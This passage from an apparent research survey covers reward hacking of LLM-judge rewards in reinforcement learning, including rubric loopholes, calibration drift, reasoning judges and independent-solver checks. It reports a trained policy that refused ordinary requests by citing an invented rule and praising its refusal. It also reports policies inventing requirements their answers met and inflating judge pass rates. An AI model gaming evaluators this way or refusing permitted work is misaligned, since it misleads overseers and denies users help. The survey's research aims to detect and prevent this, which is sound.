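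Evolving criteria improved the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over 2,500 steps compared with the initial search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. The benchmarks use different judges from the training judge. The whole reinforcement learning stage added 11.7 points on a set of four benchmarks, so most of that gain probably didn't depend on new criteria. The method also doesn't seem to need a stronger model. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, wrote the criteria and did the judging, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

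A criterion written to penalize a bad habit works only while some rollouts have the habit and others don't. If every rollout has it, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty, so the system has to catch the habit before it spreads to all of them. *DR Tulu* deletes any added criterion on which all rollouts score the same. Once a penalty has eliminated a habit, its criterion is therefore deleted, and the habit could return until GPT-4.1 detects it again. This cycle follows from the design but isn't a reported result.

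*DR Tulu* limits the number of criteria by keeping the added ones whose scores vary most between rollouts. A large spread can mean that a criterion distinguishes good answers from bad ones, or that the judge grades it inconsistently. *Rubric Dropout* tested a related method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria with a large spread. It scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2 for the fixed rubric. This was a single run with a simplified version of POW3R, but it suggests that favoring the most variable criteria can make results worse.

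### Repairing the rubric before training

Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, a rubric for a question about France's capital might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A quality judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the answer is flawed. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

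The repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the known better answer in a pair, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer.

The strongest competing method, at 74.0%, came from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which argues that reward errors among high-scoring answers matter most because training moves the policy towards those answers. A rubric that separates poor answers from good ones may be useless once every rollout is good. The method therefore refines rubrics by looking for criteria that distinguish between strong answers from sources other than the policy.

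Yang and colleagues used each kind of rubric to train three small models on 2,000 prompts. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates adjusted for length.

| Rubric used in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written in one attempt | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| Refined on strong answers | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| Repaired by RubricArmor | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

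GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward, so the check wasn't fully independent. The runs were also short, at about 47 updates (three epochs in batches of 128 prompts), while the held-out scores in *Rubric Dropout* didn't peak until step 200 or later at the same learning rate. The results show that better rubrics produce better policies early in training, but not whether the repairs keep working under longer optimization. Yang and colleagues call their own evidence on reward hacking indirect.

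### Can a list of forbidden behaviours keep up?

The simplest way to repair a rubric is to add criteria, as He and colleagues did with two against self-evaluation and incomplete endings. Their 6.7-point benchmark gain came from the whole training method, including a better judge, so it doesn't measure how much the two criteria contributed.

Some tricks recur, so a list of them is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues saw answers praise their own relevance, and answers in He and colleagues' early runs claimed full compliance, so a criterion against self-praise could help in both cases. But a list can't cover tricks that nobody anticipates, such as including Python code in a literature survey.

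The general list in Rezaei and colleagues' table comes closest to a direct test, although it describes good qualities as well as faults to avoid. It improved some results and worsened others compared with the human-written rubric alone. Criteria from comparisons did better on all four measures. Broader prohibitions, such as one against any misleading content, could catch tricks nobody has seen yet, but the judge could also make more mistakes in applying them.

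### Do these methods prevent hacking?

None of the experiments shows that changing the rubric prevents reward hacking. In *Rubric Dropout*, the 8B science policy still fell 18.0 points from its peak when training dropped 30% of the criteria, and 16.4 points when it dropped 50%. Dropout did reduce the damage compared with the fixed rubric, and this advantage lasted through two full epochs, the longest training measured.

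*DR Tulu* provides the most encouraging evidence from a long run. Its model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 59.6 after 1,000 steps to 65.6 at the end of training. But the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the models adapted to the training judge's preferences. New criteria can't remove that problem if the same judge misapplies them too.

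A developer with a good held-out judge may be able to get much of the benefit of dropout by stopping training early. In medicine, the best held-out scores for the 8B policies were 31.2% with the fixed rubric and 31.5% with half the criteria dropped. In science, they were 67.5% and 69.8%. Dropout helped mainly when training continued past those peaks.

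## Why does a calibrated judge score lose its calibration as the policy changes?

A judge can still misapply a rubric after the rubric is changed. Calibration adjusts the judge's scores to reflect how often it is wrong, but only for answers like those in the labelled sample. Training changes the policy's answers, so the adjustment can become inaccurate. Even an accurate calibration may not help training, because it usually doesn't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

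### Fitting a curve to labelled answers

To calibrate a judge, a developer collects its scores for a set of answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits a curve from the score to the share of answers that are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a curve with two parameters:

calibrated score = σ(a × logit(p) + b), with logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the judge's raw probability that the answer is correct, and σ is the sigmoid function from the earlier discussion of position bias. The parameter a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them. Isotonic regression, a common alternative, fits a non-decreasing step function without assuming a particular shape.

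The right curve depends on the sample in two ways. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

(right answers / wrong answers) × (share of right answers with score s / share of wrong answers with score s)

Suppose half of the answers in the calibration sample are right, and a raw score of 0.9 is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. The odds that an answer with this score is right are 1 × 4 = 4, so its calibrated score is 0.80. On harder prompts, where only 20% of answers are right, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, and an answer with the same raw score has a 0.50 probability of being right. Now suppose the prompts stay the same and half of the answers are still right, but the policy learns to write wrong answers that score 0.9 as often as right ones do. The odds are then 1 × 1 = 1, and the probability is again 0.50.

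A change in the share of right answers is fairly easy to correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate accuracy from the share of answers a judge accepts:

estimated accuracy = (acceptance rate − f) / (t − f)

where t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f is its false-positive rate. The formula works for any mix of right and wrong answers, provided t and f stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on human preference data by varying the balance of the two labels in the calibration sample, while the test set stayed evenly split. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.007. Their own fitted curve was off by 0.14 when one label made up 30% or 70% of the calibration sample.

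The formula fails if the policy changes t or f. Suppose 30% of answers are right, t is 0.8 and f is 0.265. The judge accepts 43% of answers, and the formula returns 30%. If training raises f to 0.50 but leaves accuracy at 30%, the judge accepts 59% of answers, and the formula, still using the old f, returns 61%.

### What a curve can and can't change in GRPO

Yu pointed out that GRPO's advantages stay the same when all the rewards in a group are shifted or rescaled equally. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. Correcting a judge whose scores are all 0.2 too high, or spread over only half the range they should cover, therefore has no effect on the policy.

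An increasing calibration curve never reverses the order of two rollouts, so a wrong answer with a higher raw score than a right one can't get a lower calibrated score. When a group contains only two different scores, any increasing curve that keeps them apart leaves the advantages unchanged. With three or more, a curve that isn't a straight line can change the advantages by changing the spacing between scores. The table transforms three invented scores with a curve that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to one of their judges (a = 0.718, b = −0.799).

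| Rollout | Raw score | Advantage | Calibrated score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −1.27 | 0.55 | −1.15 |
| B | 0.90 | +0.09 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.98 | +1.18 | 0.88 | +1.29 |

Calibration lowers every score but barely changes the advantages. If C is a wrong answer that the judge scored too high, training on the calibrated scores reinforces it slightly more than training on the raw scores does.

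GRPO also discards the judge's uncertainty when it divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a variant that only subtracts the mean, so the advantages are ±0.01 for the first group and ±0.45 for the second. With this variant, a calibrated judge has less influence on the policy when it is uncertain.

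Rounding probabilities to 0 or 1 is an extreme change of curve, and it can alter the outcome of training. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained policies to avoid harmful answers, using a judge that estimates the probability of harm. When the reward was the probability itself, harmful answers that the judge confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, according to the main held-out judge. They became more common in both runs that rounded the probability to 0 or 1. Rounding also left more groups with identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from.

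A correction can reverse the order of two rollouts only if it uses something besides the score. Landesberg and Narayan also use answer length, to correct for length bias. In their comparison of five chat systems, average scores put two systems in the right order 90.9% of the time with raw scores, 91.8% with a curve fitted to the score alone, and 94.4% with length included. The group-by-group calibration in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* can also reverse a judge's preferences.

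Suppose the labelled sample shows that a judge adds 0.03 to an answer's score for every 100 words, regardless of quality. The judge gives a 200-word answer 0.70 and a 600-word answer 0.76. Subtracting the length bonus leaves 0.64 and 0.58, so the shorter answer now ranks first.

This correction works only while length is related to quality in the same way as in the sample. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy directly on an answer key, its average answer grew from 837 to 1,049 tokens and its accuracy rose by 4.75 points. A length penalty fitted before training could have discouraged some of the reasoning behind that gain. The correction also doesn't adjust for features it leaves out, so a policy could stop padding its answers and learn a confident tone instead.

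### Training against judges calibrated at the start

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) calibrated judges once, on answers from before training, and then used their scores to train Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters received each problem and solution, but not the reference answer, and reported whether the final answer was correct. A two-parameter sigmoid curve turned the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No" into the reward. Wang's GRPO divided by the standard deviation, so the curve could change only the relative spacing of the rollouts' rewards.

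For each of the 12 pairs of judge and policy, Wang also fixed a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that score above that threshold. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Depth is the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise, so at a depth of 1 the judge accepts every wrong answer.

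| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | False-positive rate, before → steps 101–150 | Depth | Held-out accuracy, before → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 → 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 → 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 → 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 → 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
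| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 → 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.359 → 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.450 → 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.430 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.547 → 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.539 → 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
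| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.555 → 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

The largest gain in any pair's average held-out accuracy at any checkpoint was 0.037, about one standard error on the 200 test problems. Individual runs gained up to 0.085, and Wang didn't test whether the average gains were equivalent to zero, so small improvements remain possible. Meanwhile, the judges accepted more of the held-out answers in all 11 pairs where Wang recorded this.

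The effect on the meaning of a score is large. Take the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, and assume that 30% of answers are right and that the judge keeps accepting 80% of them. Before training, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.265) = 0.56

With a false-positive rate of 0.86, the chance that an accepted answer is right falls to 0.29. The judge probably came to accept more right answers too, but even if it accepted all of them, the chance would be only 0.33. Wang's held-out results are similar. At step 150, this judge accepted 91% of the answers, but only 25% of all answers were right, so at most 27% of the accepted ones can have been right.

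Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward to check whether the recipe could work, then tested the policies on 500 problems. Accuracy rose by 0.054 for the larger policy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096) and by 0.022 for the smaller one (−0.015 to 0.059). The judges are therefore a likely reason the larger policy didn't improve when trained on their scores, but the smaller one might not have improved detectably with any reward. The recipe doesn't explain the collapses, however, because the smaller policy's logged accuracy with the answer key was still 0.32 at step 150, compared with 0.02 to 0.11 under its three weakest judges.

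On the training problems, the share of correct rollouts rose early in 11 of the 12 pairs, which could be mistaken for learning. Wang examined four of these pairs at step 50. With the 3B judge, the smaller policy's random samples were correct 13 percentage points more often than before, but its accuracy when always choosing the most likely next token rose by only 0.4 points. Training had mainly made its samples more like the answers it was already most likely to give. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so it isn't a sign of hacking either.

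The wrong answers that fooled the judges contained no special phrases or other obvious tricks. In one, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the answer gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. Among 220 such answers, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Wrong answers that fooled the 3B judge averaged 124 tokens and those it caught averaged 146, so a length penalty would have favoured the ones that fooled it.

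Policies fooled better judges less deeply. Across the 12 pairs, the Spearman rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply. But size doesn't reliably predict depth across families, since depth with the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for OLMo-2-7B.

The interval around the correlation is too narrow, because the pairs share judges and policies and so aren't independent. Each pair had only two to four runs. Wang also tested whether hacking depends on the judge itself or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. Two comparisons planned in advance supported the first explanation, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two formally. The answer key's parser also added some error. A check of 300 answers marked wrong found that 17 were right, and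 12 of those came from the pair of the larger policy and Qwen2.5-7B. Correcting them lowers that pair's depth from 0.41 to 0.37.

Wang also tried to predict the depth of hacking from the calibration data alone. The slope of the curve relating a judge's raw score to correctness was the best predictor tried on the first eight pairs. But on three new judges, its predictions were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.10 for AUC. Three judges are too few to show which measure is better, but a developer shouldn't rely on the initial curve to predict how badly a judge will be hacked.

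### Testing the curve on a new policy

Landesberg and Narayan propose a direct test of whether a curve still works. The developer labels a sample of the new policy's answers and computes

residual = true label − calibrated score

for each one. The average residual is the difference between the policy's true quality and the quality the curve reports. If it is close to zero, the calibration transports to the new policy, in their terms. If it isn't, they recommend recalibrating or making no claims about absolute quality.

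A calibration curve fitted to answers from Llama 3.3 70B was tested on four other systems. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and the much more expensive GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of people. The curve passed for the same model with a different random seed or a different prompt, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a model instructed to be unhelpful. The judge rated that model's answers far too highly, with an average residual of −0.31, although it still ranked the model last. In a separate coding experiment, GPT-4o-mini's calibrated scores for its own programs were too high by 0.065.

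Landesberg and Narayan suggest labelling 50 to 200 answers per policy. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is realistic. The 95% margin of error is then ±0.11 with 50 labels and ±0.06 with 200, so the test could easily miss a smaller drift. And because a policy keeps changing during reinforcement learning, passing the test at step 100 doesn't guarantee passing it at step 200. Landesberg and Narayan tested finished systems, not policies that were learning to raise the judge's score.

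The average residual is also less relevant to GRPO than the differences in residuals between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a curve overrates confident answers by 0.2 and underrates plain ones by 0.2, and the policy writes equal numbers of both. The average residual is zero, so the curve passes the test, but training favours the confident tone. A curve that overrates every answer by 0.2 fails the test, but its error has no effect on the advantages. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a stricter version of the test that checks the residuals separately in ten bands of the score. That would catch some errors that cancel in the average, but it could still miss a bias towards a confident tone among answers with similar scores. To find such a bias, a developer would have to compare residuals for different kinds of answers to the same prompt.

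### A calibrated reward that held up

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on the policy's own answers throughout training and got a much better result than Wang's would suggest. Their judge, built by their employer FuturixAI, is a language model of about 27 billion parameters with an extra output layer that assigns probabilities to a set of options. Given a problem and a solution, it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without generating text or having access to the reference answer.

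They fitted the two-parameter curve to 1,024 labelled answers from four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, and kept it fixed. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a standard judge. This judge used the same underlying language model and calibration procedure but took its probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions.

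Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's score and the share of answers that are right, measured across ten score bands. Over the 25,600 answers sampled in each run, it was 0.074 for the new judge and 0.141 for the standard one. The new judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign that the reward rose without a real improvement in accuracy.

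The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 problems, after training.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Standard judge | 75.5% |
| New judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The new judge did about as well as the answer key, and the random reward shows that training alone doesn't explain the gain. But halving the calibration error didn't clearly produce a better policy, since the 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). This fits the argument about order, because the policy depends mainly on how the judge ranks answers to the same problem, and the new judge was only somewhat better at that. When one answer in a group of eight was right, the new judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the standard judge. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all correct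 or all wrong, so better ranking could not help.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

| | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K | MATH, difficulty levels 3 to 5 |
| Policy size | 0.5B and 1.5B | 1.7B |
| Judge size | 0.6B to 8B | About 27B |
| AUC on the policy's answers | 0.68 to 0.89 before training | 0.94 and 0.96 during training |
| Length of training | 150 to 250 steps of 64 rollouts | 100 steps of 256 rollouts |
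| Penalty for moving away from the initial policy | None | Small |
| Runs per setting | 2 to 4 | 1 |

Shorter training is not a convincing explanation. In 10 of Wang's 12 pairs, depth typically reached 0.5 within 50 steps, or about 3,000 rollouts. Hacking at that speed would have been obvious in the other experiment. Slower hacking, though, might have appeared only after step 100.

The quality of the judge is a better explanation, and it matches the correlation that Wang found. Both judges used a large, recent language model that could usually tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration probably didn't protect the reward, because the standard judge had almost twice the calibration error and its scores didn't become inflated either. They stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy, and the policy trained on them still improved by 3.35 points.

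But differences in AUC may not be the whole explanation. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the initial model mostly failed. The new judge's AUC on these problems was 0.89, about the same as that of Wang's best judge, yet the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%. In Wang's runs with Qwen2.5-7B, depth had typically reached 0.3 by about step 50. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward for these problems gave partial credit for correct steps, and their policy could write much longer solutions than Wang's. The partial credit, the longer solutions and the penalty for moving away from the initial policy could each matter, but neither study tests them separately.

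Both 27B judges were also far larger than the policy they trained, and the experiments covered only mathematics. The results may not carry over to a policy as capable as its judge, or to tasks such as essay writing, which have no single correct answer, so even a strong judge can't work one out. Agnihotri and Kapoor list both limitations.

### Recalibrating on fresh labels

The new judge lost some calibration on the hard problems, where its average probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were right. A change in the share of right answers can explain much of this. In the calibration sample, 36% of answers were right. If that share falls to 17% and nothing else changes, an answer scored 0.50 should score 0.27. The same reasoning explains why the scores were slightly too low on the full set of problems, where the policy was right more often than the models in the calibration sample.

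Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the curve on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but they haven't tried this in training. On a fixed set of answers to coding problems, refitting on 100 labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. These labels are easy to get when an answer key or a set of tests exists, but then a developer can often use the key or tests as the reward. For open-ended tasks, people have to supply the labels, and collecting 200 every 50 steps would mean 2,000 over a 500-step run.

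Refitting can't undo the kind of damage Wang measured. Suppose that late in training 30% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. For simplicity, let the reward depend only on whether the judge accepts the answer.

| Curve fitted | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (judge accepts 80% of right answers, 26.5% of wrong) | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
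| Late in training | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The new numbers are accurate again, so the developer can see that an accepted answer is probably wrong. But with only two reward values, standard GRPO computes the same advantages from the old and new curves, so the policy keeps learning what it learned before. In the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the smaller gap between the rewards would shrink each update by about 59%, slowing both the hacking and real learning.

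Fresh labels could do more if developers used them to change how the judge ranks answers, either by adding features to the correction or by retraining the judge on the answers it got wrong. But retraining may make the judge easier to hack. Wang cites experiments in which more accurate mathematics verifiers could still be hacked, especially after fine-tuning, and cautions that the link between AUC and depth may hold only for judges that haven't been fine-tuned.

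## Does it help if the judge reasons, or answers the question itself, before scoring?

Developers can also try to prevent errors by having the judge reason about an answer before scoring it, or solve the problem itself and then check whether the two answers match. Reasoning about the answer hasn't reliably prevented reward hacking. Solving the problem first has prevented it in several experiments, but only on problems that the judge could solve and that had answers it could compare with its own.

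### Judges that reason about the answer

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of reward. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight reasoning model, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning.

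The researchers used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts. In the table, agreement measures how closely a judge's scores matched those of gpt-oss-120b on existing answers, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
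|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed by the end |
| 8B, brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Showed more severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the level with long reasoning |
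| 8B, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing answers predicted these outcomes poorly. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored them. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the collapse, and a penalty for moving away from the initial policy didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

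The rising scores didn't mean better answers, however. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. When the researchers read more than 100 answers from late in the training of the Llama policy with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text praising the refusal. gpt-oss-120b still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

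Distillation may explain why the policies fooled both the judge and gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so an answer that exploits the judge can also exploit gpt-oss-120b. Policies also hacked reasoning judges trained without distillation, but those tricks didn't work on gpt-oss-120b.

Some of these tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. The same Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to add invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not score this high.

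Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got the opposite ranking in creative writing. They used online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which the judge picks the better of two answers from the current policy, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peaks, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for the others.

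The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, which also failed in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Each study also measured quality with a model that works the same way as its most successful judges. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring, while Raychev and colleagues used a 32B model that answers immediately. Raychev and colleagues suggest that preferences shared by this model and the non-reasoning judges could explain part of the lead of the policies trained with those judges. When another model compared 80 pairs of answers from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer from the policy trained without judge reasoning in 42, close to an even split.

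### A model trained on its own verdicts

Mathematics problems allow a clearer test, because an answer key can show whether the policy improved. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, with the same model as policy and judge. For each question, the model wrote four answers and then graded them without seeing the answer key. DPO made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Zhou used the answer key only to check the results.

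After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for the 4B model rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on the full test set, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers instead, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's verdicts rather than by DPO itself.

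The size of the gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let A be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. Then

pass rate = A × t + (1 − A) × f

and subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A) × f − A × (1 − t)

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Before training, A was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507. In the run for which Zhou reports the judge's error rates in full, training raised f to 0.906 while t hardly changed.

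The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because f is at most 1 and the second term can't be negative. It can be as large as 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but at most 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
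| 4B, GSM8K-style problems, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The limit holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed 1. It is more informative that the policies came so close to the limit when they were usually wrong. Zhou lowered the policy's accuracy by making it answer in a short fixed format without reasoning. The policy could otherwise have solved most of these problems, so the first two rows show what happens at low accuracy but not how often developers would encounter it. In natural code generation, where the policy could reason freely, a 1.7B model was right 30% of the time and had a gap of 0.28 before any training.

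### Writing an answer before comparing

Zhou then asked the same 4B model to grade the trained policy's answers in different ways.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer | 0.89 |
| Scores it after an instruction to recompute the solution and reject if uncertain | 0.719 |
| Writes its own answer first, then accepts only a match | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, then accepts only a match | 0.010 |

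The last figure comes from the full test set of 1,319 questions, and the others come from 128 questions. The rate of 0.012 is therefore about one mistake in 80 to 90 wrong answers, but the difference from 0.719 is far too large to be chance.

In the third row, the policy's answer was in the judge's prompt the whole time, so hiding it wasn't necessary. Unlike the first prompt in the middle rows, the second requires the judge to write down a definite answer before comparing, and it replaces the judge's overall impression with a rule about whether the answers match. With the recompute prompt, the judge can follow the policy's mistaken steps, call that a recomputation and accept the result.

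*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference answer as a hidden solver that works out its own answer independently and checks whether the policy's answer agrees. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, but it still accepted most wrong answers when it only scored them. So a judge that can solve a problem may not form an independent answer when it scores one.

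### Why an independent answer limits false positives

Suppose the judge produces its own answer without being influenced by the policy's, and accepts only an exact match. If the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by having produced the same wrong answer. This can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge was right on 93% of problems, which gives a limit of 0.07. The actual rate was lower because there are many ways to be wrong, and the judge and the policy rarely chose the same one.

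The recompute prompt's 0.719 is ten times the limit, so the judge can't have reached its verdicts under that prompt by comparing the policy's answer with an independent solution.

Average accuracy can be misleading here, because the problems the policy gets wrong are often ones the judge gets wrong too. Suppose the judge solves 93% of all problems, the policy fails on 20%, and all of the judge's errors fall within that 20%. The judge is then wrong on 0.07 / 0.20 = 35% of the problems the policy fails, and the limit rises from 0.07 to 0.35. In Zhou's experiment the policy failed on about 80% of problems, so the same overlap could raise the limit only to about 0.09. A policy that is allowed to reason and comes from the same model as the judge would be a harder case.

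### The same check as a reward

Zhou also repeated the training with this check as the reward, using the version where the judge never sees the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge, the false-positive rate on the same questions had risen from 0.65 to 0.89.

A second experiment used Gemma-3-12B as the policy. With Gemma's own verdicts as the reward, the pass rate became inflated in two of the first three runs. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently, the pass rate did not become inflated in any of the three, and the false-positive rate stayed near 0.005. The independent judge could also use up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering first.

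These runs prevented reward hacking but didn't make the policies noticeably more accurate. This may be because training was short, since each round used only 128 questions and even using the answer key as the reward raised accuracy by just 0.03. Still, the experiments don't show that the judge's reward can improve a policy much.

In principle, a policy rewarded for matching the judge's own answer can learn no more from that reward than the judge's answers contain. Suppose the judge's answer is wrong, and a group of four rollouts has two with the right answer, one with the judge's answer and one with a different wrong answer. Only the rollout that matches the judge earns a reward, so GRPO reinforces it and penalizes the other three, including the two right ones. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the same danger when the answers being judged are fixed, where a judge that is confident in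 its own wrong answer penalizes correct ones. If the judge solves the problem afresh for every rollout, the policy earns the most reward by giving the judge's most frequent answer, which may be more accurate than a single attempt by the judge.

### When the judge can't solve the task

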